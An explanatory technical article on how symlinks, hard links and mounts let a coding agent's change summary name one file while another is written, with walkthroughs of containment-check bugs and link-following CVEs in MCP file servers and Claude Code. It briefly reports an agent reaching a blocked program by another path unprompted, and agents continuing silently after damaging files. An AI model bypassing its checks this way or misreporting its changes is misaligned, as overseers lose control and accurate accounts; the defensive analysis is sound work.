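# Symbolic links, hard links and path redirection in AI agents' file writes: how a report can name one file while another changes

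## How a path name leads to a file, and where a report can go wrong

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, change them and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are widely used examples. After a task, the agent or the software around it usually gives a change summary, which mostly lists what changed by path name, as in "updated notes.txt" or "created src/app.py". A path name is a set of directions for finding a file, and those directions can lead to a different file from the one the name suggests. A summary can then name a harmless file when another file was changed.

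People rely on these summaries because they have little else to go by. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command did to the file system. The agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where they could establish how it reacted to the harm. Files outside the project were involved in 42% of the cases where they could establish the scope. These figures show that an agent's own account is weak evidence of what it changed, but not how often a misleading name was at fault, because the paper's list of causes has no separate entry for links.

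### Names, inodes and links

Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS store a file's name separately from its contents. Each file has an inode, a numbered record of its type, owner, permissions, size and the location of its data. A directory is essentially a table whose rows, called directory entries, each pair a name with an inode number. Inode numbers are unique only within one file system, so identifying a file object (the file itself, regardless of which names lead to it) requires both a device number and an inode number. The pair identifies the file only while that file exists, because the file system can reuse a deleted file's inode number for a new file.

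When two directory entries carry the same inode number, both are hard links to the same file, and neither is the original. The inode stores a count of its hard links but not their names, so a program that finds a count of two can tell that another name exists but not what it is. In *Names Are Not Objects*, a proposal for confining coding agents, Commey (2026) concludes that rules based on names cannot be trusted for a file with more than one hard link.

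A symbolic link, or symlink, is a small file that has its own inode and contains another path. When the kernel, the core of the operating system, reaches a symlink while looking up a file, it normally follows the path stored in the link. The target can be anywhere, including on another disk, and it doesn't have to exist.

A mount attaches a file system or a directory at a point in the directory tree. The path there then refers "no longer to whatever it referred to earlier", according to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*. The old contents are still on the disk, but that path no longer leads to them. Linux can also give a process a private set of mounts or its own root directory. Containers work this way, so the same absolute path can lead an agent inside a container to one file and a person reading its report outside it to another.

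When a process opens a file, the kernel follows the path once and returns a file descriptor, a small number that identifies the open file. Later writes through the descriptor go to the file the path led to at the moment of opening, even if somebody has since renamed that file or pointed the symlink elsewhere.

### One path, component by component

Suppose Ana has given an agent permission to work in the directory /home/ana/project, which is its workspace. The workspace contains notes.txt, a symlink to config/settings.ini. The inode numbers below are invented, and everything is on device 66.

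| Name | Directory that holds it | Inode | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | project (inode 5001) | 5010 | symlink containing the text "config/settings.ini" |
| config | project (inode 5001) | 5020 | directory |
| settings.ini | config (inode 5020) | 5077 | ordinary file |

The agent asks to open /home/ana/project/notes.txt for writing. Path resolution, the kernel's walk from the name to the file object, goes like this:

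1. The path begins with a slash, so the kernel starts at the root directory of the process. A path without a leading slash would start in the current working directory.
2. The kernel looks up home in the root directory, ana in home, and project in ana. Each is a directory, and the process needs search permission on every directory in which the kernel looks something up. The walk has now reached inode 5001.
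3. In inode 5001 the kernel looks up notes.txt and finds inode 5010, a symlink.
4. The text inside the link has no leading slash, so the kernel continues from the directory that holds the link, inode 5001, whatever the working directory of the process happens to be.
5. There it finds config, inode 5020, and inside config it finds settings.ini, inode 5077. This is an ordinary file with no components left to look up. The kernel checks the permissions on inode 5077 and returns a descriptor for it.

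The agent's new text goes into inode 5077. The symlink still contains the same nineteen characters, and its own modification time does not change. The agent then reports "updated notes.txt".

Whether the kernel follows a link in the last position of a path depends on the operation. In the Linux manual's example, stat and lstat both look up a file's details, but stat describes the link's target and lstat describes the link itself. An ordinary open follows the link, but a rename does not, and many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy and renaming it over the old name. Commey uses this method because the rename replaces a symlink at the destination instead of following it. If Ana's agent had saved this way, it could have printed the same two words, but notes.txt would now be an ordinary file with a new inode number, settings.ini would be untouched, and the project would have lost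 a link that something else may depend on.

A symlink in the middle of a path redirects everything below it. If docs is a symlink to another directory, then docs/readme.txt is in that other directory, but a check of only the last component finds no link because readme.txt is an ordinary file. The entry ".." refers to the parent of the real directory, so docs/.. leads to the parent of the directory that docs points to, which may not be the directory that contains docs. Links can point to further links, and Linux returns an error after following 40 of them for one path. If a symlink points to a file that doesn't exist yet, a program that opens the link with the option to create missing files can create that file.

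The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, can change a name before the kernel receives it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead, even though no link was involved.

### What "the file" can mean in a report

A sentence such as "updated the file" can refer to the requested path, which is the path name that the agent, tool or command asked to write to. It can refer to the resolved path, the name left once the kernel has followed every symlink in the requested path. Or it can refer to the file object. For Ana's project the reports would have been:

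| Meaning of "the file" | What the report would have printed |
|---|---|
| Requested path | updated notes.txt |
| Resolved path | updated config/settings.ini |
| File object | updated device 66, inode 5077 |

All of these are correct, but a correct summary still misleads when its reader wouldn't connect the name it uses with the file that the write changed. If Ana made the link and remembers it, "updated notes.txt" is enough for her. A colleague who reviews the work and assumes notes.txt contains meeting notes will overlook a change to the program's settings.

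Printing the resolved path would have helped the colleague, and it is the better default in most projects. If the target might lie outside the workspace, the full path is better still. The resolved path doesn't reveal other hard links to the file, though. If inode 5077 had a second hard link, /home/ana/shared/defaults.ini, the resolved path would still be config/settings.ini, because there is no symlink left to follow, and readers couldn't tell from it that the shared defaults had changed too. The resolved path can also be less familiar than the requested one. On a Mac, /var is a symlink to /private/var, so a person who asks for a change under /var gets back a longer path that they may never have seen.

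A summary can also name the wrong file if the program resolves the path too late. Suppose a program resolves notes.txt only when it writes the summary, and the link has been changed to point at README.md since the file was written. The summary will then name README.md, even though the write went to a different file. Device and inode numbers taken from the open descriptor avoid this problem because they identify the file that received the write. They are useless to a human reader on their own, but a program can compare them with the numbers of the file that the name in the summary leads to. If they differ, that name no longer leads to the file that was written.

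This kind of gap is much older than coding agents. NVD's *CVE-2002-0725 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes how a person on Windows NT 4.0 or Windows 2000 could use a file through a hard link and the audit trail would record the link instead of the target file. CIRCL's *CVE-2002-0725 (GCVE-0-2002-0725)* (2002) dates the disclosure to August 2002. One could argue that the log was accurate, since a hard link is as much a name of the file as any other, but an auditor would not have been looking for that name.

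GCVE's *UNIX Symbolic Link (Symlink) Following*, a listing in a public vulnerability database, describes a similar case from September 2026 in NLTK, a Python library for processing language. NLTK's downloader refused to unpack data onto a symlink but accepted a hard link that somebody had left in a shared download folder. The data overwrote a file outside the folder. The downloader reported the package as installed, but its status line covered only the package and could not show that another file had changed.

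### CWE-59 and CWE-61

Security advisories usually classify such faults by number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. The general class is MITRE's *CWE-59*, "Improper Link Resolution Before File Access", often shortened to "link following". It covers a program that opens a file by name without properly preventing the name from being a link or shortcut to an unintended resource. Narrower classes cover Unix symlinks, Unix hard links, Windows shortcuts, Windows hard links, and Windows junctions and mount points.

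MITRE's *CWE-61*, the class for Unix symlinks, has a broad description: the program does not sufficiently account for a symlink whose target lies outside the area the program was meant to work in. Its formal structure is much narrower, because MITRE treats CWE-61 as a composite, a weakness that needs several others to be present at once. MITRE lists four: predictable names or identifiers, a race between concurrent processes, a symbolic name that does not map to the correct object, and wrong permissions on a critical resource.

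Those conditions fit the classic fault on a shared Unix machine, where a privileged program writes to a guessable name in a temporary directory and another user has already put a link there. They fit coding agents less well. In Ana's project nobody guessed a name or won a race, because the link was there before the agent started. The only one of the four conditions that applies is that the name leads to an unexpected object. MITRE advises analysts to look for the underlying weaknesses and file a case under those.

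The same entry also notes that programs can have what the catalogue calls second-order symlink vulnerabilities when they start other programs that follow symlinks. MITRE considers these rarely reported but probably fairly common. An agent that does much of its work through shell commands constantly starts other programs, and checks in its own file-editing tool don't cover the files those programs open.

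In practice, people apply the labels loosely. GCVE lists 327 vulnerabilities under CWE-61, the class for symlinks. One is the NLTK case, which depends on a hard link, although the catalogue has a separate class for hard links. A search for past hard-link faults therefore has to include CWE-61 too.

Both definitions also concern access to an unintended file, but a summary can be misleading without such access. The link from notes.txt to config/settings.ini stays inside the workspace, and Ana may well have wanted it there. A containment check, which tests whether a path lies inside the permitted directory, would correctly allow the edit. Her colleague would still misunderstand what had changed.

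### Where redirections come from

Most links that an agent encounters are probably an ordinary part of a project's layout. Good counts exist for one kind of file, the instructions that projects write for coding agents. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and many other tools read AGENTS.md, so a project can give both the same text by making one a link to the other. Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026 for *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* and found at least one of the two files in 6,006 of them. CLAUDE.md was a symlink to AGENTS.md in 629 repositories, and the link ran the other way in 155. These make up about a third of the 2,388 repositories that had both names. In a smaller sample, *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) counted 35 symlinks among 367 such files.

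In those 629 repositories, an agent that writes through the link and reports "updated CLAUDE.md" has changed AGENTS.md, and with it the instructions for every other agent that reads that file. A maintainer who knows the layout will understand this, but an outside reviewer might think the change affects only Claude Code users. Both studies document the layout well, but they counted links rather than writes through them, so they don't show how often such reports are misunderstood.

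Deployment tools use links too. Capistrano, which installs new versions of web applications on servers, keeps a symlink named "current" that points to the newest release. When the developers of Smarty, a PHP template engine, fixed a link-following fault in August 2026, they took care to keep the Capistrano link and the /var link on Macs working, according to the advisory in GCVE's listing. Refusing every symlink would be simpler but would break much normal work.

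A misleading link can also come from a hostile repository or archive, and the evidence for this is also solid. The security firm Wiz found that many coding tools could write through a symlink after showing the user a confirmation dialog that did not reveal the true target, SecurityWeek reported. AWS, Google and Cursor confirmed the fault and released patches. The finding shows that shipped products had this fault, but not how often anyone exploited it. Archives have a longer record of such problems. MITRE's examples for CWE-59 include container tools that wrote outside the intended directory because of links inside an archive they unpacked. The agent program OpenClaw had a related fault. Its step for packing files to upload to a remote machine followed symlinks and could write to arbitrary files on that machine, until a release at the end of March 2026 fixed it.

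A program that the agent runs can also redirect a write. Installers and build tools routinely create links, and they may not report them to the agent. The documented case is a security flaw in Claude Code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, commands inside the tool's sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, could create symlinks to places outside the workspace. Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox, and when it later wrote to a path that passed through such a link, it followed the link without asking the user. Neither part could have written outside the workspace alone. Version 2.1.64 fixed the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) classifies it under CWE-61 and adds that reliable exploitation required an attacker to get untrusted content into the agent's context, the text the model works from. These records show that the mechanism existed in a released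 product, but they are not evidence that anyone was attacked. A careless build script could have left the same kind of link without an attacker's involvement.

Agents themselves have very likely made some of the harmless links already. Zarzycki found a coding agent's marker on the commits that created 22.7% of CLAUDE.md files, although a marker does not establish which part of a commit the agent wrote. It is more worrying if an agent makes or chooses another name to get around a restriction. Commey argues that attackers can steer agents into constructing such aliases, which is a reasonable assumption when designing a defence but applies to compromised agents. The closest to an unprompted case comes from a test by the security firm Ona. AI Productivity reported that Claude Code reached a blocked program through a different path name without being instructed to. That account is second-hand,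 and it concerns running a program, not writing to a file. An agent might create a link on its own initiative, write through it and report only the link's name, but no such case has been documented so far.

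## Symbolic links and checks that a path stays inside the workspace

When Ana gives an agent permission to work in /home/ana/project, the agent's software should refuse to write anywhere else. Before each write, it runs a containment check to test whether the requested path is inside that directory. People who read the change summary also depend on this check, because if it fails, a misleading name in the summary can stand for any file that Ana's account can change, not just another file in the project.

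A well-documented failure of a path check occurred in the Filesystem server that Anthropic published for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The server reads, writes and moves files for a model, and the person who starts it lists the directories it may use. On 30 March 2025, Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate found two faults in the check that enforces this list and reported them the same day. Beber's *EscapeRoute* prints the whole checking function, so readers can follow both faults line by line.

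### Four versions of the check

The simplest check tests whether the requested path begins with the workspace's path. The Filesystem server did this with JavaScript's startsWith function. But the match can end partway through a directory name, so /home/ana/project-old/app.py passes when the workspace is /home/ana/project, although project-old is a separate directory next to it. This fault is CVE-2025-53110. In Beber's example, the permitted directory was allow_dir, and the server also accepted the neighbouring allow_dir_sensitive_credentials. Exploiting the fault doesn't require a link, so a summary that printed the full path would have shown the wrong directory to a careful reader.

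GCVE lists an April 2026 advisory for the same mistake in the memory tool of Anthropic's TypeScript SDK. The check left out the trailing slash, so the comparison didn't stop at the end of the directory name.

A prefix test also accepts /home/ana/project/../.profile, which begins with the workspace path but leads outside the workspace. Many programs therefore handle ".." first, either by removing it from the text or by counting. A function in the *path_security* module of the Model Context Protocol's official Python SDK goes through the path one component at a time, adds one for each ordinary name, subtracts one for each "..", and reports an escape if the total ever falls below zero. It accepts a/../b and rejects a/../../b. It also accepts a file called 1.0..2.0, because it looks for ".." only as a whole component.

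The counting function doesn't catch absolute paths. In Python, joining /data and /etc/passwd gives /etc/passwd, because the second path silently replaces the first, so the module tests for absolute paths separately. Checking the text of a path can't reveal a symlink either. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, gives the example of exports/latest, a path inside the permitted directory /repo. The path contains no "..", but latest is a symlink to /private/payroll.

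Symlinks can also make it wrong to clean a path as text. Cleaning turns docs/../readme.txt into readme.txt, but if docs is a symlink, the two paths may lead to different files. When they do, a program that checks the cleaned path and opens the original checks one file and writes to another. Opening the cleaned path at least keeps the write in the workspace.

Text checks are suitable for virtual file systems, where a program can control what each name refers to. LangChain's *validatePath*, from a library for building agents, is one such check. On a real disk, the kernel resolves the names, so the check has to take links into account.

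The usual tool for this is realpath, a standard function that follows every symlink in a path and returns the resolved path. A program has to apply it to both the workspace and the requested file. On a Mac, where /var is a link, a check that resolved only the requested file would refuse everything in a workspace under /var. The program must still check that the resolved path is inside the workspace. The Filesystem server used startsWith again for this, so it would have accepted a link to a neighbouring directory whose name began with the workspace's name.

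The strongest of the four versions, used by the safe_join function in the MCP module, resolves both paths and then compares whole components. The function resolves the permitted directory, rejects absolute paths and null bytes in the caller's input, joins the input to the directory, resolves the result, and accepts it only if every component of the permitted directory matches. In a language without a ready-made comparison, a program can test whether the resolved path equals the workspace path or begins with the workspace path plus a slash.

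The table applies all four versions to paths under /home/ana. In these examples, logs is a symlink to /var/log, and defaults.ini is a hard link to a file that also has a name outside the project.

| Requested path | Plain prefix | ".." removed, then prefix | realpath, then prefix | realpath, then whole components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| project/../.profile | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |
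| project/logs/today.txt | accepts | accepts | refuses | refuses |
| project-old/app.py | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| project/defaults.ini | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

All four accept the last path because it is a hard link, which realpath cannot resolve to another path. According to the safe_join documentation, the result is also valid only at the moment of the check, so the function won't detect a directory being replaced with a symlink before the file is opened.

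A program can also have a good check but fail to run it on every path. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reported this fault in a community-made file server for MCP. Eve, who signs as an automated security researcher, built and tested the server. The server refused to read a file directly through a symlink that left the permitted directory, but its search tool returned the contents of the same file. The search checked only the directory where it started, then followed links below it. This finding concerns reading, but a tool that replaces text in every file below a directory would change outside files if it had the same flaw.

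Eve also looked at several other file servers and concluded that the fault is not widespread. The reference Filesystem server now resolves and checks every entry as it works down through a directory. That is reassuring because the server has about 2.8 million downloads a month, but a handful of projects is weak evidence about the many smaller ones.

### A refusal lost in an error handler

In the second fault that Beber found, CVE-2025-53109, the Filesystem server resolved the link, correctly found that its target was outside the permitted directory, and then allowed the operation anyway. Suppose a link inside the permitted directory pointed to a file outside it. The checking function, validatePath, went through these steps:

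1. It made the requested path absolute, removed any "..", and tested the result with startsWith. The link's own name was inside the permitted directory, so the path passed.
2. It called realpath and tested the resolved path. The target was outside, so the function raised an "access denied" error.
3. This happened inside a try block, a stretch of code whose errors go to a handler. The handler was there for new files. realpath raises an error when a file doesn't exist, and in that case the function needed to test the parent directory instead. But the handler did not look at which error it had received, and it treated the refusal as a sign that the file was new.
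4. The handler worked out the parent from the requested path, which gave the directory containing the link. That directory was inside the permitted one, so it passed.
5. The function returned the requested path as approved. When the server opened that path, the kernel followed the link to the file outside.

The mistake is easy to overlook in a code review because the line that refuses the link is present and correct. A test that used a real link to an existing file outside the directory and checked the function's final answer would have found it. The fix is to have the handler test the parent only when the error means "no such file" and pass every other error to the caller.

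Anthropic released version 2025.7.1, which fixes both faults, on 1 July 2025, three months after Beber's report. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), two entries in a public advisory database, tell users to install that version. Under the older numbering, GitLab lists versions before 0.6.3 as affected, while NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* gives 0.6.4 as the fixed version, so 2025.7.1 is the safer number to look for. The symlink fault is rated 9.6 out of 10 at GitLab and 7.3 at NVD because they use different editions of the scoring system.

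A tool's report can be misleading even when its path check is sound. Glama's *move_file*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the Filesystem server's code for moving a file. The code passes the old and new names through validatePath, moves the file using the returned paths, and then prints the names the agent gave. If the old name is a link to an existing file, validatePath returns the target's path, so the code moves the target but prints the link's name.

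If the agent asked to move Ana's notes.txt into the existing archive directory, this code would move the link's target, config/settings.ini, to archive/notes.txt. The old notes.txt would remain as a link to a missing file, and the program would lose its settings. The server would report "Successfully moved notes.txt to archive/notes.txt". Every path here is inside the workspace, so a stricter containment check would not help. The message should give the paths that the code used for the move.

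### Files that do not exist yet

Agents often create files, and realpath normally fails on a path to a file that doesn't exist yet. A containment check therefore needs a separate rule for the missing part of the path, and programmers have chosen different rules.

One option is to check a path as written when it can't be resolved. pkg.go.dev, the reference site for the Go language, documents a helper function from GitHub's agentic-workflows code that resolves both paths but uses the plain absolute path when one of them does not exist yet. If the function works exactly as documented, a new file can pass the check because its path appears to be inside the workspace, yet be written outside it because a directory in that path is a symlink leading out.

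Another option is to resolve the parent directory and then append the last component of the path. Docs.rs' *pmcp 2.8.0* shows this rule in an MCP library for Rust, and the Filesystem server's handler was an attempt at it. The rule catches symlinked directories, but on its own it doesn't cover a new file in a new directory, because the parent is missing too. It can also mistake a symlink with a missing target for a new file, since realpath gives the same "no such file" error for both and the parent directory may be inside the workspace in either case. Creating a file through the link would create its target, even if that is outside the workspace.

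To tell the two cases apart, the check can use lstat, which succeeds on a link even when the target is missing. The following algorithm works on Unix-like systems:

```
resolve_inside(workspace, requested):
    refuse if requested is empty or contains a null byte
    root = realpath(workspace)
    path = requested if it is absolute, otherwise root + "/" + requested
    remove repeated and trailing slashes from path, but leave ".." in place
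    missing = empty list

    while lstat(path) fails with "no such file or directory":
        name = last component of path
        refuse if name is "." or ".."
        put name at the front of missing
        path = path without its last component

    real = realpath(path)        (refuse on any error)
    refuse unless real begins with every component of root, in order
    return real and missing
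```

The loop removes components from the end of the path until it reaches something that exists. Suppose the agent wants to create src/reports/june.txt and only src exists. The loop removes june.txt and reports, realpath resolves src, and the comparison tests the real directory under which the new path will be created. If src is a symlink to a directory outside the workspace, the function rejects the path.

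A symlink with a missing target stops the loop, because lstat finds the link. realpath then fails, and the function rejects the path. This is stricter than necessary, since the missing target might lie inside the workspace. Python's own path resolution follows such a link to where the target would be, so the program can compare that path with the workspace. The function also rejects a path that goes into a missing directory and back out through "..". The kernel would reject that path too, but a program that first normalized the path as text would accept it.

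Code can easily remove ".." by accident, because many library functions for joining paths do so automatically. The version of validatePath that Beber analysed removed it in its first lines.

The caller should write to the path that the function returns, not the requested one. If the missing list is empty, the file exists and the caller can open it with an option that refuses a symlink as the last component. Otherwise the caller creates the missing directories and then creates the file with O_CREAT and O_EXCL. According to The Open Group's *open, openat*, the Unix standard for opening files, that combination fails if the file already exists or if the last component is a symlink, even one that points to nothing. DeSimone (1996), in *Publically writable directories*, a message to a security mailing list, pointed out that this protection covers only the last component. The directories before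 it still need the check.

The function returns the resolved path, which a yes-or-no check would discard, so the program can print that path in its summary without extra work.

### Deny rules in Claude Code

A containment check uses one boundary, but users can also write rules about particular files. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a tool use certain paths without asking, and a deny rule blocks access to paths, such as that of a password file. As with the containment check, the result can depend on whether the program compares the rule with the requested path or the resolved one.

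Claude Code has twice failed to account for symlinks when checking deny rules. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), published in October, describes the first case. If a user had denied access to a file but Claude Code could reach a link to it, the program could access the file through that link. Version 1.0.120 fixed this. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), from February, describes nearly the same fault, in which a deny rule again matched the file's own name but missed the link's. Version 2.1.7 fixed that one. The entries do not explain why the problem came back, but its return is a good reason to keep a test for every tool that can open a file.

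Both scores reflect only a loss of confidentiality, with no damage to files, and the second advisory is specifically about reading. They are therefore evidence that deny rules failed to protect files' contents from being read, but not that files were changed. The first fault is also minor by some measures. GitLab scores it 6.5, but OSV's *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025) gives it 2.3 under the newer edition of the scoring system.

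According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code checks permissions for both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. Suppose Ana allows reads in her project and denies reads in ~/.ssh, and the project contains a symbolic link called key that points to a private key in ~/.ssh. The target matches the deny rule, so Claude Code blocks the read. Without the deny rule, the allow rule would still not apply, because the target is outside the project. Claude Code would then ask Ana before reading the file, according to an earlier copy of the documentation page, Anthropic's *Configure permissions*.

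The path in a rule can itself pass through a symlink. On a Mac, /etc is a symlink to /private/etc, so a deny rule for /etc should also cover a file the agent requests under /private/etc. Claude Code has applied rules this way on macOS and Linux since version 2.1.268. Before that, a request that used the real path got past a rule written with the symlinked path.

Anthropic's documentation is less clear about longer chains of links. It states that for the /cd command, which moves a session to another directory, deny rules are checked against every link in the chain. For reading and editing, it mentions only the first link and the real file. If a link leads to a second link, which leads to a file, a deny rule that names only the second link may not apply to an edit. It is safer to write deny rules for the real file.

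Writing has stricter rules than reading. If the path Claude asks to edit is itself a symlink, the Edit and Write tools refuse and direct Claude to the target. In Ana's project, an edit to notes.txt would fail, and the agent would have to ask for config/settings.ini by name. This helps the summary as well as the permission check, because the last name the agent used is that of the file that changed. Likewise, where CLAUDE.md is a link to AGENTS.md, the agent has to edit AGENTS.md by name.

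A write can still pass through a link if a directory in its path is a symlink or if a shell command does the writing. When the path of such a write is inside the working directories but leads outside them, Claude Code asks for permission, even in the mode that otherwise accepts edits automatically, and the prompt names the resolved path. Its file tools refuse the operation if they can't resolve a path, for example because its links form a loop. When they open an approved file, they also check that the path still leads to the same place.

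These rules apply to Claude Code's own file tools, the file commands it recognises in the shell, and the targets of shell redirections. They do not apply to a Python or Node script that opens files itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for such scripts because the operating system then enforces the limits on every program the agent starts.

### What a ban on symlinks would cost

A rule that refused every path containing a symlink would break the Capistrano and macOS links already described, along with many others that development tools create. The JavaScript package manager pnpm builds a project's node_modules directory largely out of symlinks. A Python virtual environment, which holds one project's libraries, normally contains a link to a Python interpreter installed elsewhere. The build tool Bazel puts links in the workspace to its output directory, which is outside the workspace. An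 agent that could not follow these links would have trouble running the project's tests or reading its dependencies.

Some people also keep their personal settings in a Git repository and link to them from their home directory. If Ana did this, ~/.zshrc would be a link to a file in the repository. An agent working in the repository might then ask to edit ~/.zshrc, a path that is outside the workspace but resolves to a file inside it. The algorithm above accepts this edit because the file that changes is in the workspace. Claude Code's editing tools refuse it and direct the agent to the file in the repository, so the reviewer sees the same path that Git shows as changed.

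Most of these links are harmless to read through, and few projects need an agent to write through a link whose target is outside the workspace, so a reasonable policy doesn't have to ban links altogether. It would let the agent follow links that stay inside the workspace, but require it to edit a linked file by the target's own path and to ask before any write that would land outside. If a project regularly needs to write to a shared directory elsewhere, its owner can add that directory to the permitted ones, as the --add-dir option does in Claude Code. The permission then applies to the directory the owner named, regardless of which links lead there.

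## Hard links, mounts and letter case: second names that link resolution does not reveal

A hard link such as project/defaults.ini contains no path to follow, so realpath returns the requested path unchanged and the containment check accepts it. The same happens with a bind mount, which makes a file or directory appear at a second place in the directory tree. On Macs and Windows machines, several spellings of a name can also refer to one file, and some versions of realpath return whichever spelling they received. A program has to check something other than the resolved path to detect these second names.

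### Writing in place and replacing by rename

Suppose Ana once created a second hard link to config/settings.ini (inode 5077) at /home/ana/shared/defaults.ini. Permissions belong to the inode, so if the agent makes config/settings.ini read-only, defaults.ini becomes read-only too.

Hard links have two limits that symlinks don't, according to the Linux manual pages' *link(2)*. Linux doesn't allow hard links to directories, so a hard link can redirect a single file but not a whole tree. Both names must also be on the same file system, and Linux doesn't allow a hard link between two mounts even of one file system. Making the workspace its own mount is therefore an easy way to prevent an agent from hard-linking files from elsewhere into it. Links that existed before the session still work, though.

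Whether a change made through one name appears under the other depends on how the program saves. Some programs open the existing file and change its contents in place. Others write a new file and rename it over the old name. The Linux manual page *rename(2)* describes this replacement as atomic, meaning that no other program ever finds the name missing. The table shows both outcomes for Ana's file. The new file's inode number is invented.

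| | Written in place | Replaced by rename |
|---|---|---|
| config/settings.ini | new text, inode 5077 | new text, inode 5102 |
| shared/defaults.ini | new text, inode 5077 | old text, inode 5077 |
| Link count afterwards | 2 | 1 for each file |
| Report | updated config/settings.ini | updated config/settings.ini |

An agent may well do both in one task. The shell's > redirection and Python's open function in its ordinary write mode both write in place, while sed -i, a common command for editing text, creates a new file and renames it. One command could change the shared defaults and the next could separate them from the project, and the same two words could appear in the report each time.

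Replacing by rename keeps the change inside the workspace, so it is usually the safer choice for an agent. But if Ana had linked the files so that they would stay identical, her other programs would keep reading the old settings without any error. After the rename, each file has a link count of 1 and nothing in either inode shows that they used to be the same file, so a program that reports such changes has to read the link count before the write.

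Hard links can also make a move do nothing. If the old and new names already refer to the same file, the rename call returns success and leaves both names in place. A tool that calls it directly and then prints "moved a.txt to b.txt" would be wrong, since a.txt would still be there. Checking that the old name is gone would catch this.

### Finding a file's other names

A program can read the link count with the same call that returns the device and inode numbers. It should make that call on the open descriptor, so the count is for the file it is about to change. When the count is above 1, finding the file's other names takes much more work.

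The usual way to find a file's other hard links is the find command's -samefile test, which GNU's manual recommends combining with -xdev to keep the search on one file system. Blake (2010), replying to a GNU mailing list user who had proposed searching the current directory, pointed out that the other link can be anywhere on the same device. The search therefore has to start at the top of the mounted file system and go through every directory on it, which Blake called "not a trivial or fast operation". On a laptop with millions of files, it is too slow to run before every edit, and it misses names in directories that Ana isn't allowed to read.

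Some file systems already record the names that the search has to find. Code merged for Linux 6.10 added a feature called parent pointers to XFS, a Linux file system common on servers (Chandan Babu R, 2024, *Merge tag 'pptrs-6.10_2024-04-23'*). With parent pointers, each inode records which directories list the file and under what name. Oracle's *xfs directory parent pointers in uek8* demonstrates the feature on a Linux source file with one name, then again after adding a hard link in another directory. The demonstration runs the query with administrator rights, so an ordinary agent tool might need help from a privileged service. Btrfs, another Linux file system, and NTFS on Windows can also list a file's hard links.

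If there is no such list, a summary can still include the link count. A summary that said "Updated config/settings.ini, which has one other name" would give Ana's colleague a reason to ask about the other name, and Ana could run the slow search once for that file.

### What protected_hardlinks prevents

On a shared computer, one user may be able to hard-link another user's file into their own directory. Ubuntu's *File handling* gives the example of /etc/shadow, which contains users' password hashes. If /etc and /home are on the same partition, an ordinary user could link that file into a home directory. The file would keep its original owner and permissions, so the user still couldn't read it. But a privileged program working in that directory might open the file through the link, even if the program guards against symlinks.

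Linux 3.6 added a setting against this, /proc/sys/fs/protected_hardlinks. At 0 it does nothing. At 1, according to the Linux manual pages' *proc_sys_fs(5)*, a process can create a hard link to a file only if at least one of these conditions is true:

- The process runs as the file's owner.
- The process has CAP_FOWNER, a privilege that lets it act as the owner of other users' files, and its user namespace, the set of user accounts it can see, includes the file's owner.
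- The process can read and write the file, and it is a regular file without the special permission bits that make a program run with its owner's or group's rights.

The kernel's default is 0, which leaves the protection off. The default was briefly 1, but that caused "one too many breakages for Linus's taste", according to a change note in the Linux manual pages (Linus Torvalds leads kernel development). Most distributions have turned the protection on themselves. systemd, the startup system most of them use, sets it to 1 in its *50 default* file of kernel settings, and Ubuntu has had the restriction since version 10.10.

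The setting offers little protection from a coding agent. The agent normally runs under Ana's account, and Ana owns most of the files she would mind losing, so the first condition is always true for them. The setting also has no effect on links that already exist. It is more useful against other people on the same machine. In the NLTK case, where somebody left a hard link in a shared download folder, it would have limited that person to linking files they owned or could already read and write.

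### Package stores and local clones

Developers' machines contain many harmless hard links. The Linux `hardlink` tool, documented in *hardlink(1)*, finds files with identical contents and replaces the copies with hard links to save space. It can also use copy-on-write clones, which are separate files that share storage until one of them changes. Clones save space without creating a second name for the same file, so a write to one doesn't change the others.

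Package managers do much the same. pnpm keeps one copy of each package file in a central store and clones it into each project that needs it, or usually hard-links it where the file system doesn't support cloning. If an agent looking for a bug adds a line in place to a hard-linked file in node_modules, the line also appears in the store and in every other project on the machine that shares the file through a hard link. The change summary would list only one path in one project. A containment check would accept that path, because pnpm's symlinks inside node_modules also lead to a directory in the project.

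When somebody clones a repository from another directory on the same file system, Git hard-links the files in .git/objects, where it stores the project's history, instead of copying them. Git never edits these files after writing them, so sharing them is safe in normal use. The working files that Ana and the agent edit are separate copies. Cloning with the --no-hardlinks option copies the history files too.

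A rule that refused every file with a link count above 1 would therefore block an agent from reading many of its project's dependencies. Commey's prototype is a little more lenient. It asks for approval before reading such a file and looks for hard links before running a program. For most projects, it seems more practical to allow reads in known package directories and be strict about writes. Before writing to a file with a count above 1, the editing tool could stop and ask, or it could replace the file by rename and mention in the summary that it had separated the names.

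### The ONNX advisory

ONNX is a file format for machine-learning models. A large model can keep its weights in separate files, which the main file lists by relative path, so a program that loads an untrusted model has to check that those paths stay in the model's directory. OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (April 2026) described a flaw in that check. The ONNX library tested whether a file was a symlink but did not check its inode or link count, so it accepted a hard link to a private file as ordinary model data and read it.

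The fault, which scored 4.7 out of 10, exposed the contents of files without changing them. The advisory's warning that a single malicious model would be enough to steal secrets is probably too strong. Downloading an ordinary file doesn't create a hard link to something already on the disk, so an attacker would also need a program that unpacks links from an archive, or an account on the machine. The score is also based on the attack being local and difficult.

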